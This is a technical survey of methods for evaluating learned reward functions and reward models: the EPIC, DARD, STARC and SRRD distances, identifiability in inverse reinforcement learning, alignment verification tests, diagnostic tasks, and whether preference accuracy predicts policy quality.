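EPIC is a pseudometric, so the distance between two reward functions is at most the sum of their distances from any third (the triangle inequality). This helps when the true reward is hard to query. An evaluator can build one proxy that is easier to query and within 0.05 of the true reward, then measure every learned reward against it. Each learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most 0.05 more than its distance from the proxy.

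### PointMaze and the Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues tested whether distance predicts behaviour in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways, all from synthetic data generated with the true reward. Regression fitted the reward values directly, and the preference method used comparisons of trajectories. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a network learns a reward by telling an expert's demonstrations apart from the behaviour of a policy trained alongside it. They trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in a new one with the wall in a different position, and measured the policies' true return, where values nearer zero are better.

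| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, training maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
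| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances clearly separate the good ones from the bad under all three kinds of coverage. They are less useful for choosing between two good ones. The preference reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward was, but policies trained on it did better in the new maze than policies trained on the regression reward or even the true reward. Differences that small are probably due more to policy training than to the reward.

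The AIRL results show the same failure as the retraining experiments. The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards had good returns, −5.43 and −5.05, so an evaluator who looked only at those policies would have approved both rewards. EPIC detected the fault without any retraining. McKinney and colleagues also used EPIC as a second check in a ten-by-ten grid world. The learned rewards' distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 training steps, although new policies trained on the learned rewards generalised well in this environment and did slightly better than the original policies.

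Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to test whether the distances could be misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. This state is far from the agent, on the other side of the wall. A random policy rarely reaches it, and an expert policy heads for the real goal instead, so under random or expert coverage Mirage was measured as closer to the true reward than any learned reward. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. The distances exposed the fault only when coverage came from a mixture of both policies, because the expert's moves often took the agent round the wall and the random moves took it off the path to the goal.

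Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Coverage can be too broad, since drawing states and next states independently makes most of the sampled transitions physically impossible. But the mixture worked on Mirage partly by luck, because someone who doesn't know where a fault is can't be sure that the sample covers it. Training a policy can help here because the optimiser searches for high rewards. In this experiment, it found the mirage that random sampling missed.

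Larger tasks also provide some evidence that closeness predicts performance. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) trained simulated robots on many skills, each with its own learned reward, before giving them a task. For each new task, they chose the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward, without trying any skill out. On a block-pushing task, the chosen skill scored 80.2, compared with 74.3 for the best of ten skills tried in the environment and 51.5 for a random one. Results on other tasks were mixed. On a light-switch task, for example, the skills selected by distance scored 182 or 187, while a search by trial scored 208. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

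### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's canonical form averages over the rewards for many impossible transitions. This is harmless for a hand-written reward, because the formula gives a definite answer for them, but a learned reward's output is arbitrary for transitions unlike any in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

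Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment. The canonical form becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, U, S″) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S′, U, S″)]

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ one that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still involve an impossible move, since S″ follows s′ and may not follow S′, but the two states are at least close together. The Pearson distance is the same as before.

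To isolate the problem, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that was correct on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. In Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. A reward learned by regression had a distance of 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD, and policies trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. The contrast is probably larger than usual because Wulfe and colleagues chose the network's inputs in this environment to make its output unreliable on impossible transitions.

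The experiment in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, used ordinary inputs. With random coverage, EPIC placed a preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward (0.165 against 0.182), although the preference-based reward led to a return of only 32.8, compared with 82.3 for regression. DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 for preference-based and 0.050 for regression), but the gap was too small to give much indication of how different the resulting policies were.

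The choice between EPIC and DARD depends on whether the environment will change. If new kinds of transition may become possible, reward differences on those transitions matter, and DARD could miss them. If the physics will stay the same, EPIC counts differences on impossible transitions, which will never affect anything. DARD also needs a transition model. A learned model worked about as well as the exact one in most of these tests, but model errors can make different rewards look alike. DARD also does badly where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as in PointMaze with a smooth reward and short time steps, because the subtraction leaves little except noise.

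### STARC and the regret it tracks

Skalse and colleagues asked which changes to a reward preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. Besides scaling and shaping, the only other change is what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. For example, a reward of 1 for either side of a fair coin is equivalent, for every policy, to a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Rewards on impossible transitions can change freely because they don't affect the expectation.

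STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that ignores all three kinds of change. Computing one takes three steps:

1. Apply a canonicalisation that removes both shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, using any norm, so that scale disappears.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards, again with any norm or a measure equivalent to one.

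*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes STARC as a generalisation of the approach behind EPIC and DARD, with each step left open to choice. The canonicalisation that Skalse and colleagues mostly use is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and S′ is drawn from the environment's transition probabilities. The result is how much better action a is than the fixed policy's average action. In the two-state example, if the agent can choose its next state and the fixed policy picks one at random, VAL gives −0.5 for going to A and 0.5 for going to B, the same values as EPIC.

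Skalse and colleagues then define what a good distance should do. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under R₁ and R₂. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the true reward lost by using R₂ to choose π₂ over π₁. The bracket is the range of true reward between the worst and best policies. So if the distance is small, following R₂ can lose only a small share of that range. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, choosing this way between some pair of policies loses at least L times the same product. A large distance then implies that using R₂ would lead to a seriously bad choice between some pair of policies. Every STARC metric is sound and complete.

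EPIC is neither. Its regret bound is correct, and Skalse and colleagues extend it to any pair of policies, but the bound scales with the size of the reward instead of the range of returns. In an invented game, a fair coin flip after every move adds or subtracts 1,000 points, and the agent can't influence it. Both R₁ and R₂ include the coin, but R₁ adds 1 point for moving right and R₂ adds 1 point for moving left. The coin causes almost all the variation in both rewards, so they are almost perfectly correlated and the EPIC distance is about 0.0005. But a policy trained on R₂ always moves left and gets none of the points that R₁ gives for moving right. VAL averages out the coin flips before the rewards are compared, which makes them exact opposites.

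EPIC can also fail in the other direction, by assigning a large distance to equivalent rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which uses STARC for rewards learned from demonstrations, reports that S′-redistribution alone can produce two rewards with an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1. Adding a huge redistribution to one copy of a reward and subtracting it from another can do this. DARD has a similar weakness. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment that cycles through three states whatever the agent does, with two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. The DARD distance between them is positive, although every policy has the same return under both.

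STARC's last theoretical result is about uniqueness. If two distances d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete for a given environment, there are positive constants ℓ and u such that d₂ always lies between ℓ·d₁ and u·d₁. Skalse and colleagues call this "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure reward distance. That seems too strong for practical purposes, because ℓ and u may be far apart, so two STARC metrics can rank the same pair of learned rewards in opposite orders.

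In their experiment, the choice of distance within the family mattered. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, drew 49,152 pairs of random rewards, and measured how well each of 223 distances correlated with regret.

| Canonicalisation | Norm | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | L₂ | 0.778 |
| DARD | L₂ | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | L₂ | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL | L₁ | 0.873 |

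The L₂ norm takes the square root of summed squares, and the L₁ norm sums absolute values. VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of norm and distance. With a poor combination, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052. The improvement in correlation from 0.778 to 0.856 is real but moderate, since these values correspond to about 61% and 73% of the variation in regret. The experiment also measured regret relative to the range of returns, which is the definition STARC uses. Random rewards may not resemble the errors of learned ones.

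A test in Reacher, with continuous states and actions, was less encouraging. Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the values and the distances by sampling. On a scale where identical rewards are 0 apart and exact opposites are 2 apart, the estimates for four hand-written rewards were:

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
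| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. This doesn't explain why the negative reward came out below 2. Noise that differs between two rewards makes them look more unrelated than they are. Since unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart on this scale, such noise would move distances toward 1.41, which would account for errors in both directions. An evaluator who measured a distance of 0.9 between a learned reward and the true one could not tell whether the learned reward was equivalent or seriously wrong. One precaution is to include a shaped copy of the true reward in every batch and compare the other distances with the copy's distance.

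### When only a few transitions are available

All these methods average over many transitions, but real datasets are often small. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that missing transitions make EPIC's canonical values vary. They took eight states and a reward of 1 everywhere, shaped it with random potentials, and computed one canonical value 1,000 times. With every transition in the sample, the value was always 0, which is correct. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

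Their replacement is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD. It keeps the structure of the earlier canonical forms but takes averages over states that actually follow one another in the data. This leaves some shaping behind, because the states that follow s may have different average potentials from those that follow s′. SRRD adds four more terms to cancel the remainder:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, U, S₁) − R(s, U, S₂) − γR(S₃, U, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, U, S₅) − γR(S₂, U, S₆) + γR(S₃, U, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, U, S₅)]

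S₁ are states that follow s′, and S₂ are states that follow s. S₃ covers all starting states in the sample, and S₄ covers the states that follow them. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. Only the last two terms pair states that may not follow one another, though the sample is likely to include some of the required transitions.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the shaping that remains because of missing data, relative to the size of the reward, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward. The proof assumes that transitions between states that follow one another are almost never missing. These worst-case bounds don't guarantee that SRRD has the smallest error on a particular dataset.

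In simulations on a 20-by-20 grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled transitions separately from a reward and from a shaped copy of it, then measured the distance between the two, which should be zero. SRRD approached zero with much less data than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, which kept the sample below 10% of all conceivable transitions, EPIC did hardly better than correlation with no canonicalisation. The test shows that SRRD recognises equivalent rewards, but not that it can tell different ones apart, since a measure that always returned zero would also pass.

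Nyanhongo and colleagues computed rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then tried to identify which agent a new reward came from using its nearest neighbours under each distance. They used seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records, and four kinds of reward. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward, and than DARD in 24. For StarCraft II's built-in score, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5% of the time, against 67.4% for EPIC. Telling agents apart is a different task from judging closeness to a true reward, but it still requires a distance that responds to real differences.

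Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons. They object that VAL requires a value function, which has to be estimated iteratively and can take about as much computation as training a policy, the step that reward distances are supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues had argued that sampling is enough, because a neural network can learn the values of any fixed policy from sampled transitions wherever reinforcement learning is possible. Estimating the value of a fixed policy is also easier than finding a good one, since it requires no exploration or policy improvement. But this works only if the evaluator can keep drawing samples, and the Reacher result shows how noisy the estimates can be. The objection still applies for someone with a small fixed dataset and no simulator, though without a direct comparison we don't know how much more or less accurate SRRD is than STARC.

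### One-step language tasks

Most of these complications disappear when a reward model scores a whole response to a prompt. The response is then a single action, after which nothing more happens, so there is no later state to value. Shaping can add only an amount that depends on the prompt, which is the same free offset that preference comparisons leave undetermined. With γ set to 0, EPIC's canonical form becomes

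C(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − average score of responses to prompt x

DARD and SRRD reduce to the same expression, because all their other terms are multiplied by γ. VAL also reduces to this expression, since the value of a prompt under a fixed policy is the average score of that policy's responses. If all four use the same distribution of responses, an evaluator only has to subtract each prompt's average score and then correlate the results across all prompts.

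That subtraction can change the distance a great deal. Suppose one reward model scores two responses to a first prompt 4 and 2, and two responses to a second prompt 1 and −1. Another model scores the same four responses 0, −2, 6 and 4. The raw Pearson distance is 0.90, which suggests nearly opposite judgements. After subtracting each prompt's mean score, both models have scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the distance is 0.

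Even a correctly computed distance doesn't suit every use of a reward model. It ignores overall scale, so two models at distance 0 can produce different policies in KL-penalised training with the same β. Two models will also choose the same answer in best-of-n sampling if they differ only in that one exaggerates the gaps between good responses, yet the distance between them will be positive. The coverage distribution matters as much here as in PointMaze. A comparison on ordinary responses won't detect an odd kind of response that one model overrates and that the policy would eventually learn to produce in training.

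Researchers seem to have rarely used these distances for language models. Yu and colleagues consider them particularly suitable where a dataset contains true rewards, which chatbot datasets rarely do, and Nyanhongo and colleagues still mention language models only as future work. The closest published use may be in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trains simulated agents on tasks described in words. Its rewards come from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description. Such a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, so EPIC's canonical form only subtracts a constant, and the EPIC distance from the true reward is the Pearson distance over states. For a simulated humanoid, the states came from an expert policy, which gives the kind of narrow coverage under which Mirage had looked almost perfect.

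## Checking a reward function recovered from demonstrations

An evaluator can always check whether a recovered reward would produce the same behaviour as the demonstrations it came from. Passing this check is weak evidence that the recovered reward is correct, because many different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Ng and Russell identified this degeneracy, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't remove it. The most that demonstrations can reveal about the reward depends on how the demonstrator makes choices.

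### What demonstrations can identify

Suppose a hospital robot delivers ten trays a day, nine with meals and one with medicine. A green button sends a tray to the east ward, and a red button sends it to the west ward. A meal is worth 10 points in the east ward and 9 in the west. The medicine is worth 100 points in the east ward and nothing in the west.

Ten green presses by a perfectly rational demonstrator show that east is better for both kinds of tray, but not that a mistake with the medicine is 100 times as bad as a mistake with a meal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, an optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that leave the same actions optimal in every state. Recorded trajectories reveal even less about states that the demonstrator never visits.

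A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who never does. The *Boltzmann-rational* model assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's *advantage*. The advantage is zero for the best action and more negative the more return an action loses. With β = 1, the demonstrator sends 27% of meals to the wrong ward but almost never sends medicine to the wrong one, so we can tell from the error rates that the medicine matters more. The *maximum causal entropy* model assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Under either model, unlimited demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which changes the ranking of policies in that environment.

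A better algorithm can't overcome these limits. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour also produce identical data, so no estimator can distinguish them (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result for entropy-maximising demonstrators from small, discrete state and action spaces to general ones.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the same hospital with the same wiring. But if an electrician swaps the two buttons, pressing green may now send a tray west. That never happened before the swap, so the demonstrations contain no information about its reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, the recovered reward could take any value on average and still fit the original demonstrations. The result applies when the reward can depend on the next state as well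 as the current state and action. A developer could avoid this problem by making the reward depend only on the tray and the ward, but that works only if the true reward does too.

### How a second environment or discount helps

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write out every reward that explains an entropy-maximising demonstrator. If π is the observed policy and λ the weight on randomness, then for any function v of the state, the reward

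f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · average of v(s′)

makes π optimal and has v as its value function. The demonstrations therefore leave one number undetermined for each state. Setting v to zero everywhere gives λ log π(a | s), which rewards an action just for being common in the demonstrations. This is also the demonstrator's advantage function. Yu and colleagues note that the network in AIRL, the method behind the two worst learned rewards in PointMaze, ends up representing the advantage function, so the developer still has to extract a reward from it.

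Observing an agent with a different discount can show which of two rewards is right when both fit the demonstrations equally well. For example, suppose an agent with λ = 1 can move freely between two places, A and B. One reward gives 1 point for each choice to go to B or stay there. Another gives 2 points for each step that starts in B, so the points arrive one step after the choice. With a discount of 0.5, those 2 points are worth 1 at the time of the choice, and both rewards predict that the demonstrator chooses B 73% of the time. With a discount of 0.9, the first reward still predicts 73%, but the second predicts 86%.

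Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two different discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same function of state and action in both. A deadline can have the same effect. If nothing counts after the last choice, the second reward gives the demonstrator no reason to end in B, and the predicted share falls to 50%. Cao and colleagues also generalise a 2018 result by Fu and others, who introduced AIRL, by giving conditions for identifying a reward that depends only on the state.

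The two settings have to differ enough for the difference to show in the data. With discounts of 0.50 and 0.51, the second reward predicts 73.1% and 73.5%, and that gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 50,000 observed choices. A person's discount is also hard to change, so varying the environment is usually more practical. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses environments one at a time, favouring those informative about parts of the reward that earlier environments covered poorly.

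*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a result by van der Laan and others that the reward is exactly identifiable if the analyst knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Doing nothing might be such a policy.

### Scoring a recovered reward

The simplest score is *action match*, the share of the demonstrator's choices that an optimal policy for the recovered reward would also make. *Expected value difference* is that policy's regret under the true reward. It requires knowing the true reward, so researchers mostly use it in simulations. A *transfer score* is the same difference measured in a changed environment, after training a new policy there on the recovered reward.

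These scores can disagree completely. In the hospital, suppose three methods recover three different rewards:

- "Green button" pays 1 point for pressing green, wherever the tray goes.
- "Meals correct" has the true values for meals but swaps the two wards' values for medicine.
- "Medicine correct" has the true value for medicine but swaps the two wards' values for meals.

The best policy earns 9 × 10 + 100 = 190 points a day. The last column gives the loss after the electrician swaps the buttons.

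| Recovered reward | Action match | Expected value difference | Difference after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green button | 100% | 0 | 109 |
| Meals correct | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| Medicine correct | 10% | 9 | 9 |

Action match ranks "Meals correct" far above "Medicine correct" because it counts every choice equally, even though "Meals correct" loses 11 times as many points. Expected value difference ranks those two correctly but gives "Green button" a perfect score. After the swap, a policy trained on "Green button" sends everything west and earns only 81 points. The other two rewards depend on where the tray arrives, so new policies trained on them press the opposite buttons.

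A transfer score covers only the change the evaluator tried, which in the PointMaze experiment was a wall in a new position. Obtaining the score also requires running a new policy, and Nyanhongo and colleagues warn that training policies may be unsafe in settings such as healthcare or autonomous driving.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports regret in the new environment, as well as errors in the reward and in the value functions (the expected returns from each state and from each action). Comparing the recovered values with the true ones can expose errors that haven't yet changed the best policy. But potential shaping lowers each state's value by its potential, so a reward that produces perfect behaviour can still have a large value error. The reward error has the same problem because it is calculated by simply subtracting one reward from the other.

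Differences in reward between actions are often more informative than absolute values. *DIML* (2026), which infers incentives from the behaviour of several learning agents, compares actions by the difference in their rewards, so any constant added to both cancels. It also changes the agents' learning parameters and checks whether the inferred incentives predict what the agents do next. In the hospital example, a similar check could test whether the recovered reward predicts what the demonstrator would do after the buttons were swapped.

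If more than one reward fits the data, an evaluator can compare the set of rewards that fit with the set that would fit perfect data. The usual measure is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) calls this approach the standard workaround but has a weaker aim, which is to find a reward under which the other players would respond approximately as they would under the true one.

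### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All the identifiability results assume that the demonstrator chooses according to the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* examines what happens when the model is slightly wrong.

Suppose the demonstrator's discount is 0.91 but the analyst assumes 0.90. The demonstrations can't rule out potential shaping at the assumed discount, so the analyst might recover

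R + 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = R + [0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is shaping that doesn't change which policy is optimal at the true discount, but the last term penalizes entering s′. Suppose R gives 1 point for going to B, and Φ is 1,000 at B and 0 at A. The penalty for entering B is then 10 points. The recovered reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, but a policy trained on it with the correct discount would go to A.

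The paper proves that an analyst who assumes the wrong discount, however close to the true one, can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the recovered reward and the true reward. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. On this scale, unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart and opposite rewards are 1 apart.

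The same holds for errors in the assumed dynamics. If the analyst believes a coin is fair, demonstrations can't rule out a reward of 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails, which averages zero. If heads really comes up 51% of the time, each flip is worth 20 points on average.

Small errors in the observed policy can matter even when the model of the demonstrator is right. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 chooses B 50.2% of the time if B is worth 0.01 points more than the alternative, and 49.8% of the time if it is worth 0.01 points less. These two rewards are opposites, but a thousand observations are too few to distinguish them reliably. A wrong β does less harm, because it only rescales the recovered reward.

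These are worst cases, and practical algorithms may avoid some of them. For example, a method that prefers small rewards is unlikely to choose a potential of 1,000. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests restricting the set of candidate rewards, but this helps only if the set still contains the true reward. It also cites experiments by Chan and others with models from behavioural psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the recovered reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. This suggests that a rough model may still be useful, though without a guarantee.

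Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a method generally can't infer both what a demonstrator wants and how they choose actions from the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may like stairs and choose well, or dislike them and choose badly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the connection between behaviour and what people want from a dataset of other demonstrations, which have to come from people who choose actions in the same way as the demonstrator.

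A practical check is to fit the reward several times with different plausible discount factors and transition models. If policies trained on the resulting rewards behave differently, the recovered reward depends on those assumptions, and the demonstrations alone don't support it.

### Testing alignment with a few questions

An evaluator may only need to know whether a reward leads to the right policy, not the whole reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare their approach, a short set of questions that works for any robot, to a driving test. They call a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward.

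Their main result assumes that the human's and the robot's rewards are weighted sums of the same features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the human's optimal policy. If a is optimal for the human and b is not, then

w · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

The test checks whether the robot's weights w′ satisfy the same inequality for every such pair of actions in every state. If they do, every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward is also optimal for the human's. A reward of zero everywhere correctly fails the test because it makes every policy optimal.

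Many of the inequalities follow from others, so a short list is often enough. In a grid world where the robot has to cross an island to a goal, two questions were sufficient. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more ground, and the other that it would rather cross ground than enter water. Failing the test doesn't prove that a robot is misaligned. A robot that always takes one of two equally good routes is aligned, but it fails if it rates the other below a bad route.

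The number of queries depends on what the evaluator can observe. An evaluator who can read the reward weights needs one query, and one who can see only the rewards of individual states needs at most k queries to reconstruct k weights. If the evaluator can see only which action the robot takes, exact verification is impossible, since the robot might choose differently the next time. In random grid worlds, asking for actions along a few informative trajectories was nearly as accurate as the exact test. Asking only about the states where the choice matters most took many more queries, which were often redundant.

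People usually can't write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences between pairs of driving trajectories. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one needed only six of the 100 preferences collected. In a pilot with real human preferences, accuracy fell to 72%. A pilot can't show how much of that drop came from inconsistent answers and how much from features that didn't capture what people cared about.

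They also prove that two queries can be enough to check approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and reward. Each query reveals the robot's entire optimal policy in an environment designed by the tester, so the result is more a proof of what is possible than a practical test.

The guarantees depend on the robot acting rationally on the reward it reveals. This assumption isn't needed when testing a reward function directly, because its scores answer the test questions. The assumption about features is harder to avoid. Brown and colleagues note that the features can come from a neural network, but if people care about something that none of the features measures, no question built from those features will reveal the omission.

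### Diagnostic environments

A recovered reward can also be wrong because of a fault in the learning method or its code. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built small tasks that, like unit tests, each isolate one possible fault. They trained each method on demonstrations or comparisons generated from a known reward and measured the resulting policy's return under that reward.

In the RiskyPath task, a safe route leads to a goal worth 1 point, while a shortcut is equally likely to reach the goal or lose 100 points, for an average of −49.5. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator can choose among whole trajectories, including those where the shortcut reaches the goal, so it may wrongly infer that the shortcut is attractive.

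In InitShift, the demonstrator and the learner start in different places. The demonstrator always goes to the best outcome, which is on a branch the learner can't reach, so the demonstrations contain no information about the learner's two options. Comparisons between those options would provide that information.

EarlyTerm tests whether a method handles the constant that can be added to every step's reward, which demonstrations leave undetermined. Adding 1 point per step doesn't change the best behavior if all episodes have the same length, but it can if the agent can end an episode early. The task has two versions: the agent should continue when each step earns 1 point and stop when each step loses 1 point. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to behave so that a second network can't distinguish it from the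 demonstrator. Two implementations matched the expert when continuing was right but did worse than random when stopping was right. The third succeeded only when stopping was right. An evaluator who ran only one version could have mistaken a bias toward continuing or stopping for successful learning.

On a curve-tracing task, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert's return, while another did worse than random. A poor result for a published method may therefore come from the implementation rather than the method.

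Christiano and colleagues' method, which learns from comparisons between clips, had trouble with the Branching task, where only one sequence of ten two-way choices earns any reward. A random policy finds that sequence about once in 1,024 attempts, and until it does, there is no clip of the sequence to prefer. Freire and colleagues tried several changes to the method and got the most stable results by taking a random action 10% of the time when collecting clips for comparison.

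## Testing preference accuracy and what it predicts about the trained policy

Measuring a reward model's preference accuracy requires one pass over a fixed dataset, so it takes much less compute than training a policy and evaluating it. But accuracy is useful only as far as it predicts how good the trained policy will be.

### How to run the test

The evaluator first chooses prompts like those the reward model will be used on. These are the training prompts for policy-gradient training, and the prompts users will send for best-of-n sampling.

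The responses used to test accuracy can come from the policy or from other models. Policy-gradient training applies the reward model only to the policy's own responses, so accuracy on other responses can be misleading. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model entirely on other models' responses. It correctly ordered 76% of pairs from other models but only 59% of pairs from the policy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

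Each prompt can have two or more responses. When there are more than two, a common rule is to count a success only if the best response outscores all the others. Guessing then succeeds 25% of the time with four responses, so 60% accuracy is a much better result on sets of four than on pairs.

The result also needs a margin of error. At 70% accuracy, 1,000 independent comparisons give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a 2-point difference between two reward models tested on different samples could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same comparisons helps because both are then scored on the same hard pairs.

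### Why equal accuracy can mean unequal policies

Suppose four responses to a prompt have true qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A reward model called Low-swap ranks them correctly except that it reverses the two worst. High-swap reverses only the two best. Top-only puts the best response first and ranks the other three in reverse order.

| Reward model | Ranking, worst to best | Pairs right | Average quality, best of 2 | Quality, best of 4 |
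|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 of 6 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Low-swap | 1, 0, 2, 3 | 5 of 6 | 2.17 | 3 |
| High-swap | 0, 1, 3, 2 | 5 of 6 | 2.17 | 2 |
| Top-only | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 3 of 6 | 1.67 | 3 |

Low-swap and High-swap have the same accuracy, and they do equally well when they choose between two different responses drawn at random. When they choose among all four, only the top of the ranking matters, so Low-swap returns the best response and High-swap doesn't. Even Top-only, which gets only half the pairs right, beats High-swap.

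### How well accuracy has predicted results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship in a synthetic setting. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 combinations. They optimised a policy against each model, once by best-of-n sampling and once by PPO without a KL penalty.

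They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved. For example, suppose the gold score is 2 before training, 6 after training on the gold reward, and 5 after training on a substitute. The policy trained on the substitute achieved (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 75%, of the possible improvement.

The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. These are fairly high correlations, although Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. The Kendall correlations of 0.66 and 0.47 imply that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Still, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. The design probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it usually is, because these reward models differed only in how many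 wrong labels they had learned from. Reward models from different developers also differ in their base model, their data and the kinds of mistakes they make.

Frick and colleagues compared the accuracy of reward models with real users' judgements of the language models trained with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine public reward models scored them. For each reward model, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a copy of the language model to favour the top-scoring response over one of the others. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained copies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

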